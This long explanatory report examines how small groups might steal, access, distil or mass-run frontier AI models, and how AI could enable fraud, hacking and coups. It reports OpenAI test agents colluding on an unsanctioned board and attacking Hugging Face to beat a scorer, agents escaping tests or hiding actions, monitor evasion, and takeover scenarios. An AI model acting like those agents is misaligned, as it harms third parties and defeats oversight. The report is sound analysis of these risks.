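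| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 is the most relevant level for small groups, since a rich gang or a billionaire who hired ten good hackers would roughly match the attacker it describes. A billionaire could also match the budget in the SL4 row, but would struggle to buy the legal cover and access to communications networks that state agencies have.

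Laboratories rarely say which security level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives only a personal estimate because the information isn't public. Anthropic came fairly close to doing so in May 2025, when it introduced security measures called ASL-3. It said they should stop most attackers without a state's resources, including organised criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is a little less than SL3, which covers insiders, and Anthropic was judging its own defences. SL5 is probably still some way off for every laboratory. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out only in 2026.

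A large model's file size makes it harder to steal. A model with 1.1 trillion weights takes up roughly 600 gigabytes when compressed to about 4 bits per weight. If a data centre let only one megabyte per second out to the internet, copying that much would take almost a week, during which someone might notice. Anthropic's 2025 security measures included limits on outgoing data. Such limits work only if every copy of the weights is kept on systems that have them, and the speaker in *Security* says that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though probably not for much longer.

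Two well-known leaks required no break-in. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama models. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. The French company Mistral confirmed it was a compressed version of one of its older models, and its chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

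Neither model was at the frontier, and Meta had already given Llama to many outsiders. There seems to be no public record of anyone stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. In October 2026, Reuters wrote that few thefts of weights are known, in a report on letters that Representative Ro Khanna had sent to the laboratories.

This is stronger evidence about criminal gangs than about state agencies. If a gang had published or widely sold the weights of a leading model, people would probably have recognised the model. A state agency would keep its copy secret, and the developer might never find out about the theft. Developers can also keep security breaches secret. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology worked from employees' discussions. The public learned of this more than a year later, from The New York Times. OpenAI's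 executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hacker apparently didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

### Taking training secrets

In that break-in, OpenAI lost know-how, which is harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights in one place, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, according to RAND. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to obtain it and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some secrets.

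The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

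Ding's files described Google's AI chips, the network hardware between them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They contained no finished model that he could run. The files might have saved years for a company that wanted to build a large data centre, but a gang with 20 rented chips could have done almost nothing with them.

Other secrets would be more useful to a small group, such as a method that made training ten times cheaper or a recipe for better training data. These could be short enough to memorise and would help someone with a modest budget, though the group would still need people who understood them well enough to apply them. Google could help to put Ding on trial, but a conviction doesn't make someone forget what they have learned. The main protection after a leak is that methods go out of date.

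### Using a model without permission

In April 2026, a few members of a private group on Discord, a chat service, began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and had limited access to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this, citing documents and an unnamed person. The group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

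One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic, and the group used that person's credentials. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group guessed where the model was located using information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. So the group needed a well-placed member and some guesswork, but apparently little hacking skill.

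The users kept getting answers from the model until at least the day Bloomberg published its report. They used it for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's source said they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. There is no sign that they got any model weights. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own.

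David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If each of 2,000 people independently had a 0.1% chance of sharing their access, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86%. Lindner also said that if a "random Discord online forum" could get in, China must already have done so, but that doesn't follow, because the forum had a member with working credentials.

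Anthropic could end this kind of access, and two months later it went further. It disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals away from them, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. But the power to cut off a user is of little use until the provider knows about that user, and in April Anthropic was still investigating after the press had the story.

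Most illicit users can buy access without knowing anyone at a contractor. One source is stolen credentials. Companies that use AI models have digital keys that charge usage to their accounts, and criminals who find or steal a key can use it themselves or sell access to it. In 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig named this "LLMjacking" and estimated that it could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. That December, Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen customer keys to reach OpenAI's image models on Microsoft's cloud, bypassing the safeguards, and selling the service to others, who made abusive images with it.

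Resellers also sell access through accounts they open themselves, often under false names. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so customers there use intermediaries called "transfer stations", which forward their requests and hide where they came from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

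A small group that buys access through a reseller doesn't have to deceive the AI company itself. But the reseller can read everything the group sends, and could keep it, sell it or hand it to the police. The group also can't easily check that the answers come from the advertised model rather than a cheaper one. And the AI company's safeguards still apply unless the reseller has found a way around them.

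### The distillation campaigns

Some of these resellers' biggest customers were apparently AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation against people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen, in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Anthropic called the alleged Qwen operation the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

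| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Not broken down in the press reports |

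The Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days through almost 25,000 accounts, or about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a keen human user could easily send. Anthropic says a single prompt may look innocent, and the pattern shows only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. It traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods and other account data, some of which it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

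Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, but others have made accusations similar to Anthropic's. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs. In September 2026 the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a public warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu), and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

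China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that companies all over the world use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP. The ministry also said that American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. But Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and broken terms, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address.

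### How much ability gets copied?

The accusers think distillation explains much of China's progress in AI. The three agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' development. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and Anthropic attributes the progress "in significant part" to such capabilities.

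Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he takes Anthropic's February figures and assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Lambert considers that enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for the comparable stage of its training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 2 to 4 billion tokens, and he expects their effect on its next model to be negligible.

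His main argument is that copied answers contribute less to the finished model as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training. Developers now start by training a model to imitate good answers, which another model can write. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing power at this stage. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, also argues that distilled data helps a model at the start, but the large gains come later.

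Copying is also harder than it sounds. Lambert says that answers from a given teacher sometimes make the student worse for no obvious reason, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. Copiers still have to experiment to find out what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that a lack of chips was holding China back, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He would have less reason to worry about chips if copying were enough.

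The two sides contradict each other about Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Before the agencies published, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. Anthropic had also disabled Fable 5 for everyone in June, which would have left less time for copying. The agencies may have seen evidence that Lambert hadn't, but their document has problems with dates elsewhere. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download it.

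The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek can't have paid much for that data, though. Even 10 billion tokens at $40 per million, the current list price for output from the leading American models, would cost only $400,000. The objection makes more sense if it refers to what American companies spent developing the abilities that DeepSeek copied.

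Nearly everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, the US government wants to justify its chip controls, and Lambert and the Zyphra developer both use distillation in their own work. Outsiders can't settle the question, because that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. Transformer says nobody outside knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. Still, Lambert's account explains more of the evidence. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so the answers were clearly useful, but they are most useful to a company that already has the chips and researchers to exploit them.

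A model distilled from another may be able to overtake it. Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet so well from versions of Opus. His example counters US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

### What a small group could do

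Unauthorised use is the easiest of these routes for a small group. The group needs a stolen key, a reseller or a friend with access, and it gets the real model rather than an imitation. A fraudster or hacker who needs help for a few weeks may not mind losing an account, since they can buy another. A long project is riskier because every request passes through the provider's systems and leaves a record.

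Almost no small group could carry out distillation on the scale of the Chinese campaigns. At the same list price, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million to $16 million, though resellers may charge less. Lambert says this stage of training usually takes on the order of a million exchanges, which would cost $400,000 to $1 million. The group would then need engineers to turn the answers into a better model.

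Copying one narrow skill can be far cheaper. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model, to train an open model with 32 billion weights. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $19 at October's rental price. The trained model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. The open model had probably learned most of the mathematics already, and the examples taught it to reason at greater length.

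Distillation works less well for the most dangerous knowledge, because a distiller can copy only what the teacher model will write, and closed models refuse many requests about weapons and hacking. The student model could still pick up general skills in reasoning and coding, and its owner wouldn't have to train it to refuse. Anthropic expects that illicitly distilled models won't keep their teachers' safeguards. Providers can also spoil the data. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes official advice to vary the answers that suspected copiers receive, or to move them to a weaker model without telling them. A company with researchers and a testing system might notice, but a small group could easily train on the bad answers without realizing it.

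Stealing a leading laboratory's weights from outside is probably too hard for most small groups if the laboratory's defences are anywhere near SL3. An insider makes it much easier. In the Llama, Mistral, Ding and Mythos cases, the material apparently got out through someone with legitimate access, and only the OpenAI hacker seems to have broken in. A billionaire would therefore probably get further by bribing an employee than by hiring hackers, and a gang could threaten one. Either would still need servers to run the stolen model.

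A small group can also rely on someone else to copy a restricted model. If Moonshot distils Claude and publishes the result, anyone can download it, including people who couldn't have distilled Claude themselves. The group would have to wait around half a year for each new level of ability, going by the recent lag of open models, but it wouldn't need false accounts or a contact inside a laboratory.

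## What could one actor do with thousands of AI copies?

Raising and training each skilled programmer takes more than twenty years, but copying a trained AI model takes minutes. Amazon's open model Ergo is a file of about 594 gigabytes in compressed form. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about eight minutes, and the copy would have all the skills of the original. If someone later improves one copy with more training, the owner of the other copies can give them the same improvement by loading the new file.

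The number of AIs a group can run at once depends on how many chips it has and how well it uses them. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, points out that people can copy software freely but have to pay for every extra piece of hardware.

### Deriving the number

A "copy" here means one running instance of a model, with its own task and its own working memory. Copies on the same chips can share one set of weights, so a group doesn't need another 594 gigabytes of memory for each copy.

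A cluster that can train a model can run a great many copies of it. If the model has N weights, and training it on D tokens takes T seconds, the cluster performs about 6ND / T operations per second. A copy that processes r tokens per second needs about 2Nr. Dividing the first by the second gives

copies = (6ND / T) / (2Nr) = 3D / (Tr)

If a developer trains a model for 90 days on 15 trillion tokens (roughly what Meta used for Llama 3), the same computers could then run about 290,000 copies of it at 20 tokens a second each. The model's size doesn't affect this number, because a larger model takes proportionally more computing both to train and to run.

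That assumes the chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it. They usually don't, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that companies get 5% to 30% of their chips' peak speed when running models, compared with around 40% in a good training run. If running is a tenth as efficient as training, the cluster can run 29,000 copies.

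For a model with 100 billion weights, this cluster would have about 2,900 H100s and run 29,000 copies, or ten per chip. Renting it for the 90 days would cost about $17 million at October's prices, far less than a frontier training run.

### From one server to a thousand copies

A group that stole or downloaded its model wouldn't have the cluster that trained it. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and Ergo's weights take up 594 of them. The remaining 46 gigabytes have to hold the working memory of every copy. Epoch AI allowed 6.6 gibibytes of working memory for a home model handling about 8,000 tokens of text. If each copy needed the same amount, the server would have room for about six.

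Even at 5% of their peak speed, the chips could process about 3,600 tokens a second, enough for 180 copies, but there isn't enough memory for that many. Adding servers quickly eases this limit because they can divide one set of weights between them. Twelve servers would have room for about 1,000 copies.

| Copies of Ergo | H100s | Rent per month | Price to buy, at $35,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
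| 6 | 8 | $16,000 | $280,000 |
| 1,000 | 96 | $190,000 | $3.4 million |
| 10,000 | 960 | $1.9 million | $34 million |

These figures could be several times too high or too low, because agents on long tasks need more working memory and some newer models are designed to need much less. The group would also need an engineer who could make twelve servers work together. But it seems that a rich gang or a mid-sized company could run a thousand copies, and a billionaire could run ten thousand.

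Buying the same output from a leading American company would cost much more, about $2.1 million a month for a thousand copies writing 20 tokens a second at $40 per million tokens. The provider could also watch all of the copies.

### How much work does a copy do?

Epoch AI converts tokens into human work in two ways. The first is based on thinking speed. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A copy running around the clock at 20 tokens a second processes 1.7 million a day, the equivalent of seven people. The second is based on the tokens a model uses to complete a task. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, the same copy does the work of two people at best and a fifth of a person at worst.

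Both conversions apply only to tasks the AI can already do. Milkweed's *Compute as People* offers a rougher conversion with the same limit, estimating from list prices that half an hour on one H100 is worth an hour of an expert's time. At that rate, the 96 chips in the table would match about 580 full-time experts, at around $330 a month each.

Most published estimates of the number of AI workers are far higher than 1,000, because they concern the largest companies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a human-level AI that takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year each. In the *Compute Forecast* of the AI 2027 scenario, a leading company is running a million superintelligent copies at the end of 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei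 expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. None of the areas of work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

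| Source | Hardware | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula above | A cluster that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days | 29,000 to 290,000 | Copies at 20 tokens a second |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | 7 million (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million) | Human workers' worth of output, on tasks AI can do |
| Cold Takes | Enough to train a human-level AI around 2036 | About 300 million | Human-level AIs running for a year |
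| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's compute in late 2027 | 1 million | Superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed |
| Anthropic | One internal platform in August 2026 | 30,000 | Agents running at once |

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different amounts of hardware. The largest data centre of late 2026 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If each copy needed as much compute as Karnofsky assumes, that would be enough to run 1.6 million copies for a year, rather than 300 million. Epoch AI's estimate is higher than the formula's because Epoch assumes OpenAI has the equivalent of 480,000 H100s just for running models.

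A thousand copies also don't do the work of a thousand good employees. The investor Tom Tunguz, writing about OpenAI's figures, notes that a 40-fold rise in spending on compute bought only three times the work-hours. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. If each of 1,000 agents finished three tasks a day, and half of those tasks needed ten minutes of someone's attention, the owner would need about 31 full-time supervisors. Hiring them would undo much of the advantage of having AI staff, though a small group could instead give its agents easier work or accept more failures.

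Copies of one model share its blind spots, so asking a hundred of them to check a plan is much less useful than asking a hundred different people. The copies are most useful on work that splits into many separate pieces whose results a computer can check.

### Hacking and fraud

A con artist who tailors a scam to each victim can handle only a few at a time, so mass fraud has usually meant sending everyone the same crude message. Thousands of AI copies could hold a separate, tailored conversation with every target.

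If a typical conversation took 50,000 tokens, 1,000 copies could hold about 35,000 a day at around 18 cents each. With an average loss of $1,000 per victim, the scheme would cover its computing costs if one conversation in 5,500 succeeded. A human who earned $2 an hour and spent an hour on each conversation would need one success in 500 to cover their wages. Cheap copies would therefore make it worth approaching people criminals now ignore.

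Besides computing, the group needs phone numbers or accounts to reach people and bank accounts to receive the money. Telephone companies and banks can shut these down. Thousands of copies writing in a similar style would also give investigators many samples to learn from.

Hacking has the same economics, because software can try the same flaw on thousands of targets. An actor could use attacks like those GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's security fixes against anyone who hadn't updated. Before today's agents existed, Brookings' *Democratizing harm* observed that cheap off-the-shelf AI was making terrorist and drug-trafficking groups able to run cyberattacks and online influence campaigns, which had once been the work of well-resourced states.

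Defenders can run copies too, and they have many more chips. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Software companies now leave some flaws unfixed partly because fixing them takes programmers away from new features. They wouldn't face that tradeoff if programming cost almost nothing. A small hospital could have AI security staff on duty day and night. But the essay also says that attackers may adopt the technology sooner.

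That concession matters a lot for a group that needs to succeed only once. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading hosted models to analyse the July 2026 attack on their company, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore turned to an open Chinese model, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, which also reports that such safeguards did not hinder the attacking agents.

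### Research on weapons and on AI

More copies speed up a project only to the extent that it consists of thinking, writing and calculating. If f is the share of the original time that AI can take over and s is how many times faster AI does that share, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

If half of a project is laboratory work that AI can't speed up, even infinitely fast AI can only double the project's speed. If 80% of the project is desk work and AI does that part 100 times faster, the project goes about 4.8 times as fast.

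Windows on Theory argues that attackers seeking biological, chemical or nuclear weapons lack more than information. They also have to get materials, make the weapon and deliver it without anyone noticing, which limits what AI copies could add to weapons research. The essay treats biological weapons as the most worrying because the materials and equipment may already be within many people's reach, which leaves knowledge as the main obstacle. But one copy that knew enough could remove most of that obstacle. More copies would help much less, unless the group had a great deal of design work to divide among them. For biological weapons, the quality of the best model a group can get therefore probably matters more than the number of copies it can run.

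AI research is mostly computer work, and here the evidence is stronger. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave nine parallel agents an open-ended problem in AI safety. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a common forum. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they had closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. The task suited the agents because they had a score to improve, but almost any organised group could afford $18,000.

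METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a whole company, where humans still direct the work. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

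Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to tell by how much. Staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Since progress only about doubled, either they overestimate the effect or something other than their own output limits the company's progress.

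Chips for experiments are a likely bottleneck, and they would hold back a small group far more than a leading laboratory. In the AI 2027 forecast, the leading company devotes 6% of its compute to running its AI researchers and 35% to the experiments they propose. At that ratio, a group that ran 1,000 agents on 96 chips would need another 560 chips for their experiments. The agents could save the group a lot of trial and error by repeating what others have published. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that, on one test, models went from reproducing the results of about 20% of papers in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. This ability would help a group catch up with published work, but overtaking a leading laboratory would take many more chips.

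Some writers fear a runaway process in which AI systems that do AI research build better versions of themselves. *Counting AGIs* notes that thousands to tens of thousands of people have produced recent AI progress, so a similar number of human-level AI workers should speed it up considerably. It also gives reasons why the process might not run away, such as AI ability levelling off near that of humans. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that extreme scenarios of this kind may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. If one happens, it will most likely start in a company with hundreds of thousands of chips. The main risk from a small group in this scenario is that it might steal the resulting AI or be careless with a copy it owns.

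### Power without people who can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to process paperwork, and any of them can refuse, resign or warn somebody. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing the people a coup depends on.

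Windows on Theory gives the example of a government that uses AI tax inspectors against its political opponents. The AI inspectors "would not leak, whistleblow, or resign". The fear that human inspectors might do so restrains leaders even when none of them does. In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, goes further and says that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He says that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best models, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

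An AI can refuse an order too, and developers train models to refuse some. The essay argues that this probably won't be enough. An AI working on classified material sees only what its users show it, so it may not realise that its task is part of a power grab. Governments will also press for models that refuse less. The essay opposes letting an AI leak secrets on its own judgement, and proposes instead to give legislatures, courts and journalists strong AI systems to monitor the government. Refusals are less of an obstacle for a small group with an open model, which can train them away.

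Even so, this danger comes much more from people who already hold power than from gangs or sects. A president commands an army, and the head of an AI company may control millions of copies. A group with 1,000 copies has no legal authority, few weapons, and opponents with far more AI. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that competing AIs would fail to keep each other in check if they sided with each other against people. That argument doesn't apply to a human plotter whose copies are loyal, because other people's copies would presumably be loyal to their own users and could still keep the plotter's in check.

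A small group could more plausibly gain secrecy, because a project that needs only three people is much less likely to leak than one that needs 30. Police forces rely heavily on informants, and a criminal organisation that used AI for its back-office work would have fewer people for them to recruit. But its servers would also hold complete records of its business, which could be very useful to anyone who seized them.

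### Owners who lose control

All of this assumes that the copies do what their owner wants, but in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents didn't. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had given them roughly 200 impossible tasks. It hadn't given them internet access or any way to talk to each other. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents still ended up on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged around 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

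No human told the agents to carry out the attack, which was part of their attempt to beat the automated scorer. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents described "sacrificing" their own results for the benefit of the "swarm". The cybersecurity executive Art Gilliland told ITPro that an agent had run unchecked for a full weekend before anyone could reconstruct what happened.

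Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the attack, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an experienced observer's impression, and nobody knows how to measure how close a takeover is. But the attack had precedents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May METR had already documented 44 cases of agents at leading companies deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

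Windows on Theory uses the term "bounded misalignment" for failures in which a model pursues its task in a bad way but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. The July attack fits that description, since the agents were trying to get a better score. According to the essay, this is reassuring because an AI monitor with a different task should have no reason to join in. The attack makes this less reassuring, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately formed a common project, and a monitor from the same family of models might also be open to persuasion. METR's team had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records. The team noticed no lies but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

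A small operator would start from a worse position than OpenAI. The agents in the July test were set to refuse fewer hacking requests, and a criminal group would want the same from its own agents. Such a group would probably have no security team and be unable to bring in METR to investigate.

Anthropic uses a monitor to check every action of the agents on its internal platform before they carry it out. Raj reports that in a sample of more than a billion decisions from August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in all. If that sample covered everything the 30,000 agents did that month, 1,000 similar agents would attempt about 700 actions a month that the monitor would block. Many of these are probably harmless mistakes. Without a monitor, all 700 would go ahead, and the agents' owner would find out about the serious ones afterwards, if at all.

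The harm runaway agents could do depends on whether they can find their own hardware. Karnofsky describes an AI that breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits human helpers, earns money and rents more servers. He thinks it might look to outsiders like a small firm trading on the stock market. He borrows Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world in which anyone with enough computing power can create many AIs.

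For now there are practical obstacles. A copy of a model like Ergo needs almost all the memory of eight expensive chips, and the owner of such a server would usually notice somebody else using it. Rented servers require regular payments. Agents still fail at many long tasks, and running a secret business would take months. These obstacles will shrink as models improve and more companies rent out suitable servers. But an agent can do a lot of damage by attacking another company without overcoming any of them, as the July agents did from inside the laboratory that was testing them.

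### If the copies could suffer

If AI copies could suffer, running thousands of them in secret could itself be a serious harm, even if they never affected anyone else. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom argue that because digital minds would be so easy to copy, their interests could come to morally outweigh those of humans through numbers alone.

Nobody knows whether AI copies could be conscious, and scientists have no agreed test for consciousness that works on software. A model's output about its own feelings is poor evidence either way, because it was trained on text by people who have feelings, and its developer can train it to claim or deny having them. Some philosophers think the right kind of computation would be conscious whatever it runs on. Others think consciousness requires a living body. On that view, AI copies would not matter morally for their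 own sake, however many there were.

Multiplying by the number of copies doesn't remove this uncertainty. If there were a 1% chance that a model could suffer, 1,000 copies would mean ten suffering minds on average, but because the copies are alike, there would be a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of up to a thousand. It also isn't clear how to count minds. A thousand copies working on different tasks might be a thousand minds or one mind in a thousand places, and people disagree about whether two copies doing exactly the same thing would suffer twice as much as one.

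If AI models can suffer, they may be treated worse by a small group that runs them on its own hardware. A company with a public reputation might look for signs of distress in its models and change how it treats them. A private owner could run copies without pause, or train them on whatever caused them distress, and nobody else would know. The owner could also train them never to complain, which would remove one of the few signs that anything was wrong.

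Concern for the copies and concern for people are both reasons to worry about hidden clusters, but the two could sometimes conflict. The usual ways to keep an AI under control are constant monitoring, retraining and deletion, and some of these might wrong an AI that had interests of its own. Karnofsky accepts that AIs may deserve rights and would welcome a compromise with them. He doesn't think this is a reason to let them take over, because the AIs that won might have goals that include no concern for suffering.

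## What happened when other dangerous technologies spread?

Private sellers, sects and criminals got hold of dangerous technologies long before AI agents existed. Their success depended heavily on what had to change hands, which could be a million machined parts, a computer file, or a skill that nobody had written down.

### A private seller of nuclear technology

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan came closer than anyone else to running a private nuclear weapons business. In 1972 he joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast enough to concentrate the form a bomb needs. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Urenco's Dutch partner had him translate designs for its more advanced centrifuges in 1974, which gave him 16 days alone with the designs. In December 1975 he left for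 Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time in 1978.

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed, and began using his buying network to sell as well. openDemocracy dates his first major deal to 1987, when Iranian officials in a Dubai hotel room paid about $3 million for a set of designs. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) describes how the business grew from second-hand centrifuges to an entire enrichment plant for Libya.

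| Customer | What Khan sold or offered | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Designs, then over 2,000 centrifuge components | Struggled at first, but had developed at least ten centrifuge models by 2023 |
| Iraq | A bomb design and help with enrichment, offered in 1990 | Apparently refused, suspecting a trap |
| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges and measuring equipment | Built its own centrifuges, though its first bomb test, in 2006, used plutonium |
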